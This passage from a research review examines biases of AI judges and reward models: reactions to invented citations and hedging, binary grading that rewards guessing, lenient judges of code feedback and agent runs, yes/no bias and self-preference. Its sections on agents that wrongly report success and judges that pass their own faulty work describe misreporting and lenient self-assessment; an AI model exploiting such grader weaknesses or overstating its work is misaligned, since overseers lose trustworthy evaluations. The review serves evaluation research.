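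Another test found the opposite reaction to citations. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took 150 questions with two answers each and added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one answer, leaving its wording otherwise unchanged. The citation was sometimes on the better answer and sometimes on the worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had a citation, by 6 points for the better answer and 12 for the worse. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose the cited answer less often, by 32 to 39 points for the better answer and 14 to 36 for the worse.

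These judges were therefore more likely to penalize an answer for citing an invented source than to favor it, which led them to reject many better answers. It is unclear whether this is a bias, because an answer with a fabricated source arguably deserves less trust. Some of the citations were also absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela about a quiz question on a bird leaving its nest. As Lukassen and colleagues note, only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalize those too.

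Judges may trust citations that look plausible and distrust ones that look fake, which would reconcile the two studies, but neither study tested this. The studies also differ in other ways. Yin and colleagues made the citation part of the claim, changed the right answer as well, and asked judges only which answer was correct. Lukassen and colleagues used mostly newer judges, asked them to weigh six qualities, including helpfulness and level of detail, and had them briefly explain each choice.

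Appeals to popular opinion had less influence. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the five 2026 judges chose that answer 1 to 9 percentage points more often, compared with 17 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### When the judge cannot check the answer

TruthfulQA's questions have settled answers that probably appeared in a strong model's training data. A judge assessing a new research result or a statement about a company's private records lacks that advantage and may have to rely heavily on the wording. None of these studies tests the strongest current judges on such cases. The closest evidence comes from small judges and reward models.

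*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries with the same content, one of which was made more assertive. This shifted verdicts toward the assertive summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. The shift grew to between 8 and 14 points when the judges had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The paper's explanation is that judges give assertive writing extra credit on criteria such as fluency. It reports no margins of error. Unlike the judges in EMBER, these models favored assertive text over plain text, perhaps because the researchers changed the tone of the whole summary rather than just inserting a stock phrase.

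According to *One Bias After Another*, reward models should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. This standard allows a small deduction for hedging a right answer. However, all the reward models in the study preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer expressed uncertainty.

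This preference may come from the human choices that developers use to train reward models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses how models express doubt, cites earlier findings that reward models score plain statements above emphatic ones and give hedged statements negative scores, the same order as in EMBER. EMBER's human participants ignored hedges, but they had a reference solution. People who compare answers for training data often have none, so they may treat a hedge as a sign of a weak answer.

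### How a grader can reward guessing

A grader can discourage honest doubt even if it doesn't react to wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes *binary* grading, in which a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better policy even when p is tiny.

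*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language-model judge that scores answers from 1 to 10. The judge is told to give 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below a partly invented reply. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining.

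To see the effect on a ranking, suppose three models take a 100-question test. All three know the answers to the same 60 questions. On the other 40, their best guess would be right 10 times and wrong 30 times. The first model states its guesses as fact, the second gives the same guesses with a hedge, and the third says "I don't know". An exact binary grader and a judge with GPT-4o's acceptance rates from EMBER both score the models. The judge accepts 92.7% of plain right answers, 73.7% of hedged right answers, 17.9% of plain wrong answers and 11.4% of hedged wrong answers. We assume it never accepts "I don't know".

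| Policy on the 40 uncertain questions | Errors stated as fact | Score from the exact grader | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the guess as fact | 30 | 70 | 70.3 |
| Give the same guess with a hedge | 0 | 70 | 66.4 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 60 | 55.6 |

The hedging model gives the same answers as the bold model, but it also warns the reader about all 30 errors. The exact grader gives no credit for those warnings, and the judge scores the hedging model almost 4 points below the bold one. About half of that gap comes from right answers that the judge rejects because they are hedged. The rest comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts more often when they are stated without a hedge. Both graders rank the abstaining model last, although it makes no false statements.

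Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, each wrong answer loses 1 point. The bold model then scores 70 − 30 = 40 from the exact grader, and the model that abstains scores 60.

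The scoring rule also affects what models learn. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards for training small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Rewards that included a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, produced well-calibrated models, whose stated confidence matched how often they were right.

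### When confidence is evidence

Giving weight to confidence is not always a bias. If models hedge more often when they are wrong, a hedge is evidence of an error, and a judge with no better way to check should use it.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how strong this evidence is when nobody has asked the model to say how sure it is. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by about 2.2 (24.7 divided by 11.1). The absence of a hedge lowered those odds by a factor of only about 1.2, because most answers of both kinds had none. In all, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. A judge that knew nothing except the wording would be justified in marking down hedged answers, but would have little reason to give extra credit to the others. The wording separated right answers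 from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. (On this measure, 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.)

Explicit statements of confidence have similar limits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models, before reinforcement learning, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when they were wrong. The meaning of a phrase also changes with the subject. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the phrases that accompanied the most accurate answers in one domain often ranked differently in another, so a judge can't discount "I'm fairly sure" by the same amount in every domain.

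Well-placed hedges are useful, however. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested two ways of placing them in an experiment where people worked with an AI system. Hedges placed on exactly the system's wrong turns cut acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns changed little, from 79% to 74%. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty brought no significant improvement, and 13 of those 42 hedges fell on correct turns.

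A judge can therefore use confidence without bias if it can't check the answer more directly, if the model it is judging hedges more when wrong, and if the deduction for hedging is no larger than that tendency justifies. The judges in EMBER's question-answering test had a reference solution, so they didn't need to rely on hedges. These conditions also don't justify the scores of the reward models that preferred a direct error to a hedged one, because both answers were wrong.

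Some of the errors on the confidence benchmark are easier to defend. The test pairs assertive wording with wrong answers, reversing the usual relationship between confidence and accuracy, so a judge that sensibly relied on tone when unsure would lose points. Training can also break that relationship. If the judge rewards assertive wording, a model can learn to drop its hedges without becoming more accurate.

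## Do judges accept work too easily?

Many judges accept work too easily, but others reject too much. Changing the prompt can also make the same judge more lenient or stricter. Judges of programming feedback and of AI agents accepted a large share of bad work. Judges that compared restaurant recommendations with customer reviews caught almost every error but also rejected many correct recommendations. Leniency is separate from the biases toward style and confidence, because a judge can be lenient even toward plain, modestly worded answers.

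### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested judges on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs submitted by high-school students. Language models wrote comments explaining the mistakes, and human experts marked the comments from six of these models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen models then judged the comments. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results, and the corrected program that came with the comments.

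Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. At least 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no vote among these judges could have caught them.

The study covers one task and uses models from 2025 or earlier. The task is harder than it looks, because the judge has to work out what the student's program does, what the student intended, and whether the comment describes the mistake correctly.

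### How rare errors hide leniency

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, which makes the leniency hard to see in summary figures. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and 56 of the 75 invalid ones. It would therefore label 94.4% of the comments valid, less than 2 points above the true share. It would be right 91% of the time, but a program that always answered "valid" would be right 92.5% of the time.

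The table shows what happens to the same judge as bad work becomes more common.

| True share of good work | Share the judge reports as good | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 70% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 60.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 20% |

The judge would give a score of 79% to a model that is right only one time in five. It would also understate the differences between models, because its Youden's J is only 0.21. In the human labels, 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's comments were valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. This judge would reduce that gap from 8.9 points to less than 2.

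A lenient judge can even understate a score. If f is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate, the errors cancel when the true share of good answers is f / (f + r). The judge overstates the score below that share and understates it above. For the judge in the table, the errors cancel at 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows the same reversal with a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, for which the errors cancel at 75%.

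Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least lenient of the 14 judges. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. By the signal detection formulas, its discrimination (d′) is about 1.1, the same as that of a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore seems to have applied a stricter threshold without being better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

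When 7.5% of comments are invalid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates imply an accuracy of about 82% and a reported score of 81%, more than 11 points too low. A developer who picked a judge by its accuracy, or by how close its score came to the truth, would instead choose the judge that accepts three quarters of the invalid comments. The largest error that Jain and colleagues report for a single judge was also an underestimate, in which the judge found 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid when the true figure was 92.8%.

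### An early model of leniency

Researchers had already noticed leniency in simpler tasks. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose paper has the same title as Soumik's, *Judging the Judges*, had judges mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The judges had reference answers, and people agreed with one another on almost every item.

To estimate leniency, the researchers assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it says "correct" with probability P₊, whether or not the answer is correct. A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge tends to accept when it fails to assess the answer properly. It follows that

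sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

false acceptance rate = (1 − P_c) × P₊

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c, so in this model P_c is Youden's J. The last two columns below show the results of applying these formulas to the published estimates.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Implied sensitivity | Implied false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |
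| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | almost 100% | 34% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 6% |

P₊ was above 0.5 for most of the judges, but JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, was strict. A high P₊ does little damage when P_c is also high. Llama 3 70B accepted about nine in ten of the answers it failed to assess properly, but there were few of these, so it accepted only about 12% of wrong answers.

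The wrong answers that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B accepted most often were underspecified. For example, one question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and an answer gave "Edward" and "Mary" where the reference had "Edward VI" and "Mary I". GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of underspecified ones.

Whether this counts as leniency depends on how strict the human graders are. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model and two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the researchers accepted, and accepted about 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were factually consistent but underspecified. The researchers often forgave missing detail, which the human graders of the trivia answers treated as an error.

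### Agents that wrongly report success

A judge of an AI agent has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked, from a record that includes the agent's own account of its work. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs by agents that click, type and enter commands to operate websites, phone apps and desktop software. Three people labeled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs and failed in the other 57%.

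The researchers tested 27 judges, seven of which are shown in the table. By default, each judge saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, then judged the run a success or failure. The hard set contains 284 runs, 70% of which are failures. The human annotators had initially disagreed on most of the runs in this set.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures rejected, hard set |
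|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |

False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by about three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of this imbalance arose because the judged work contained more failures than successes. A judge with the same error rate on both would still have made 1.3 false acceptances for every false rejection.

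Sun and colleagues attribute two thirds of all errors to judges accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete. They describe this as the leading error of every judge, but that doesn't fit the strictest ones, such as GPT-5.2, whose rates imply about 119 false rejections and 45 false acceptances.

The lenient judges were not always worse at telling success from failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a d′ of about 2.8 on the full set, compared with 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet accepted more failed runs but rejected fewer successful ones, so the two judges differ mainly in their threshold for accepting a run.

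The researchers changed the input to see what the judges relied on. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Showing a different selection of screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts. Rerunning a judge on identical input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9%, so the choice of screenshots had no effect beyond this random variation.

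The researchers conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots, and that a confident closing claim can therefore fool them. The tests only partly support this. The screenshot tests left some screenshots in place, whereas the text test removed all of the text. Most of the useful text also recorded the agent's actions, such as what it typed. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning but kept its actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, although 11.6% of verdicts changed. A direct test of whether closing claims fool judges would add a false claim of success to a failed run and change nothing else.

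The low rates on the hard set also partly reflect how the researchers built it. They chose many failures whose records looked like those of completed tasks, and these failures had misled trained people too.

### Leniency or a preference for "yes"?

A judge that accepts too much may be lenient about quality, or it may simply tend to answer "yes". In the second case, changing the question could reverse the error. The judge would accept too much when asked "Is this answer correct?" but reject too much when asked "Does this answer contain an error?"

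Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question states. Five models answered questions about legal texts, with each question worded in several ways. The neutral wording offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, all five models answered "no" to the direct yes/no question more often than they had chosen the second label. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

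Braun's English results fit a tendency to reject the label named in the question better than they fit Braun's conclusion that the models lean toward "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Under the neutral wording, GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. When the question was whether it disagreed with the first label, "no" meant choosing that label, so consistent verdicts would have produced 2,129 "no" answers. GPT-4o gave 1,476. Braun reports this as an increase by comparing it with 1,265, which is the count for the opposite verdict. All five models said "no" less often under the "disagree" wording than their neutral verdicts implied.

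In later work, some models were biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". They measured bias as accuracy when the right answer was "yes" minus accuracy when it was "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would score +1 and one that always answered "no" would score −1. The scores ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and gpt-oss-120b −0.32.

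Small changes in wording had large effects. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of questions that asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 66% of those that asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". The second form is ambiguous, since "Is it not correct that…?" can invite agreement. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these figures may overstate the bias of a judge that reasons before it answers.

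A preference for "yes" can't directly explain the leniency toward programming feedback or agents, because the judges labeled feedback "valid" or "invalid" and agents' work "success" or "failure". They could still prefer the favorable label, but neither study tested this.

Examples in the prompt can create such a preference. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B judge answers to questions about videos against reference answers. They put four worked examples in the prompt and varied how many ended in "yes". For one dataset, they compared the model's verdicts on 200 fixed answers with a human consensus, which accepted 56.5% of them.

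| Examples in the prompt | Judge accepts | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted 94% of good answers and rejected 24% of bad ones, close to the rates for programming feedback. An equal skew toward "no" had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so "yes" examples strengthened that tendency and "no" examples only offset it. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset.

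However, the researchers used only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. The result may not extend to larger judges. But it does show that a prompt can make a judge look very lenient when the same model would be roughly neutral with balanced examples.

### When judges reject too much

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used 19 tasks, shows the opposite error most clearly. In one task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and service. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, and the flawed one is Chateau West, which is too expensive. In one of the seven review excerpts, a reviewer complains about an $80 meal.

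The recommendation came with one of four accounts of how the assistant had reached it:

- no account
- a four-step summary
- a walkthrough that claimed to check each requirement
- the same walkthrough, with an added claim to have rechecked one particular requirement, which was the one that the flawed recommendation broke

Some reviews named the restaurant they described, and others did not. The five judges returned 4,551 usable verdicts across all the combinations. The judges were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence. The table gives the results for reviews without restaurant names. The sign of c is reversed from the original paper, so a higher c means a stricter judge.

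| Account | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Walkthrough with added claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

A false claim to have checked the requirement did not hide the error from the judges. When they rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the requirement the restaurant failed 98% of the time. But more detailed accounts led them to reject more correct recommendations.

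The judges clearly became stricter, but the steady d′ is weaker evidence that they distinguished correct from flawed work equally well. They caught almost every error, and when the detection rate is near 100%, a few verdicts have a large effect on d′. They missed about 4 of 285 flawed recommendations without an account and none with the walkthroughs. Youden's J is less sensitive to these small changes, and it fell from 0.60 to 0.40. With the walkthroughs, the judges caught only a few more errors and wrongly rejected another fifth of the correct work. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed error does.

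Naming the restaurant in each review removed much of the problem. The next table shows the share of correct recommendations that each judge rejected, first with no account and then with the walkthrough and added claim.

| Judge | Reviews without names | Reviews with names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
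| Claude Opus, two versions | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear change |

When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the judge's stated reason for about 60% of its wrongful rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when the names were included. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the judge said no review confirmed that the restaurant met a particular requirement, treating missing proof as proof of a fault. In most of the others, it cited a negative comment in the reviews. Real customers wrote the reviews, so some of the "correct" restaurants may have had real weaknesses.

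Length alone probably doesn't explain the effect of the accounts. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 98% of correct recommendations with the ordinary walkthrough and 96% with the longer version. Its average stated confidence was about the same for wrongful rejections (94.4 out of 100) as for correct acceptances (94.9).

Judges can also be strict when they give marks on a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human raters on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts. Three inexpensive 2026 models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave lower average marks than people on six of the seven sets. The gap was widest on essays by English learners, where people gave 36.3% of their marks in the top two of five levels and none of the models gave more than 4.2%. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left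 out, so the lower marks don't necessarily mean that the judges were stricter than people under the same rules.

### What predicts the direction of the error?

Even accurate judges can differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the correct solution supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. On 124 items where nearly all judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b was a false rejection, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so self-preference may have contributed to Gemini 3.7 Flash's false acceptances.

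The same study found that longer prompts made judges stricter. False acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt, but 52.4% with detailed instructions, examples and a checking procedure, while overall accuracy barely changed. Reducing the amount of reasoning had no clear effect on leniency. However, when at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on an item, the study used the majority verdict as the gold label. On those items, the figures show how a judge differed from the other judges, which could all have been wrong.

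Results on code are also mixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed matched correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. By contrast, *SLMJury* (2026), whose tasks included mathematics and general reasoning, found that false acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors of its three best small judges.

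Judges can err in both directions, and their mistakes help explain why. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judges accepted faulty code most often because they overlooked wrong behavior, such as a missing check that the task explicitly required. They rejected working code because they misread a statement, didn't recognize a standard library component, or objected to something unrelated to correctness. A judge that looks harder for faults may find more real ones but also report more that don't exist.

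Judges probably also accept bad answers more often when they can't see evidence of the errors. In the restaurant tasks, a review that exposed the error was always in view, and the judges almost never missed the error. Judges of agents usually saw only the last five screenshots of a run that could last 100 steps, so they might not have seen the evidence of failure. On the hard set of agent runs, judges also had more trouble catching failures that required reading the screen than failures of planning, which were often apparent from the agent's text.

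Judges can accept bad work even when the evidence against it is visible, if they have to interpret that evidence. The judges of programming feedback could see the student's program and the test results, but still accepted most of the invalid comments. They had to reason about the code to find the fault, whereas a restaurant review stated it outright. The judges, instructions and base rates also differed between these studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility. The evidence for an effect of labeling is stronger, because Chen and colleagues changed only the restaurant names, and all five judges then rejected fewer correct recommendations.

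## Why do judges have these biases, and do stronger models lose them?

Stronger models are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so style and confident wording mislead them less often when one answer is clearly wrong. But they don't reliably stop preferring their own answers, and judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Researchers give three main explanations for the biases: models learn preferences from human choices, they judge by appearance when they can't check correctness, and they favor text that resembles their own. The evidence for each explanation is incomplete.

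### Tastes learned from people

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose longer, more polished or more agreeable answers, a model can learn to favor those features, including when it acts as a judge.

People seem to prefer answers formatted in markdown, and judges often prefer them more strongly, as in Soumik's comparison of people and judges. The judges' stronger preference could still come from people. Suppose 57 of every 100 people prefer the markdown version of two otherwise equal answers. A model trained to predict the more common choice does best by picking markdown every time, so a slight preference among people can become a consistent one in the judge.

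This explanation fits judges' bias toward agreement less well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that judges favored sycophantic answers but people did not, so the judges were not exaggerating a majority human preference, unless the people who labeled the training data had different tastes from those in the study.

The best evidence that training data matters is that the newer reward models penalized verbosity after their developers removed the preference for long answers from the data. But those models also differ from older ones in other ways. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model, one on the original human choices and one on choices balanced for length and formatting, and compare them as judges.

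### Appearance as a substitute for checking

In the formatting tests, a mild preference could decide the verdict when two answers were equally good, but rarely did when one was clearly wrong. The same bias should therefore appear larger on data where the answers are close in quality, or where the judge can't detect the difference, than on data with obvious errors.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six models for 12 biases by having a language model alter an answer or the instructions, then checking whether the verdict changed. They reported larger biases on preference data (439 pairs) than on factual questions (500 items from mathematics and science), where the gaps in quality are clearer. But they tested each bias on only one set of data. They used the preference pairs to test position, invented citations and majority opinion, and the factual questions to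 test length, emotional tone and overlooked fallacies, so the difference may come from the biases rather than the data.

Other evidence supports part of the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a judge without reference answers that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. This shows that difficulty causes errors, but not that the judge relied on the answers' appearance instead.

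### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge that often chooses its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because a strong model's answers may be better. Two studies from 2026 addressed this problem in different ways.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model chose a designated answer both times when neither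 answer was its own.

| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Capability did not predict self-preference. Yang and colleagues measured how often each judge picked the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Across the 20 models, the correlation between this ability and self-preference is about 0.17, which is well within chance for so few models. The two DeepSeek models both scored 82% on this test, but the newer one showed much more self-preference. Yang and colleagues also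 suggest that stronger models may be more biased, but the data are too weak to support that.

The paper's baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a style, though the paper presents it as a way to do so. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and it corrects only for inconsistency. A judge that writes in markdown and favors markdown would get a positive score even if it favored everyone's markdown equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could likewise reflect a preference for something that other models do more often. The quality scores also came partly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favored markdown in Soumik's tests, so some of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal in content.

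In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured self-preference using criteria that a program can check. One set came from instructions such as "no commas", and the other from the hidden tests of 177 programming problems. Twelve models judged one another's work and their own. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives some of the ratios, with 95% confidence intervals.

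| Judge | Instructions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

On programming, several judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the work was their own than when it was another model's. On instructions, the ratio between these two likelihoods was above 1 in 11 of 12 cases, but Pombal and colleagues count only two of the 12 as statistically significant.

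GPT-5's ratio of 20 may make its bias look more harmful than it is. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed other models' failures. A rise from 0.1% to 2%, for example, gives the same ratio as a rise from 1% to 20% but does far less damage.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by people, GPT-5 raised its own final score by between 4 and 5 points out of 100, after adjusting for how strictly it grades in general. The smallest Gemma model raised its own by almost 11. The researchers had no mechanical check for these criteria, so they treated the majority vote of five judges as correct. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. This fits the idea that bias has more influence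 where checking is hard.

### Familiarity, recognition or the same mistake twice?

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a common explanation of self-preference, which is that models favor text that is familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and *perplexity* measures how unexpected the text is to that model. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model. If low perplexity makes an answer seem more fluent or correct, the model will overrate its own work even without knowing who wrote it.

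Familiarity can't fully explain self-preference, because a simple preference for familiar text would make every model favor itself, and nine of the 20 models did the reverse. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more closely related to the length of a judge's own answers and its ability to recognize them than to perplexity. This suggests that recognition plays a role, though being told who the author is may matter little. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review earlier verdicts, its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points between verdicts labeled as its own and the same verdicts labeled as another model's. However, that experiment tested verdicts, not answers.

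A simpler explanation is possible for code. A model that misreads a problem may write a faulty program and then, as the judge, misread the problem in the same way and pass the program. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest one. But a mistake that is hard to see only for GPT-5 would barely change the average across 12 judges, so grouping the programs this way wouldn't control for it. A judge that repeats its own misreading would be too lenient toward its own work without favoring it in the ordinary sense, and hiding the author's name wouldn't help.

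### A lean toward one slot, or an unstable verdict?

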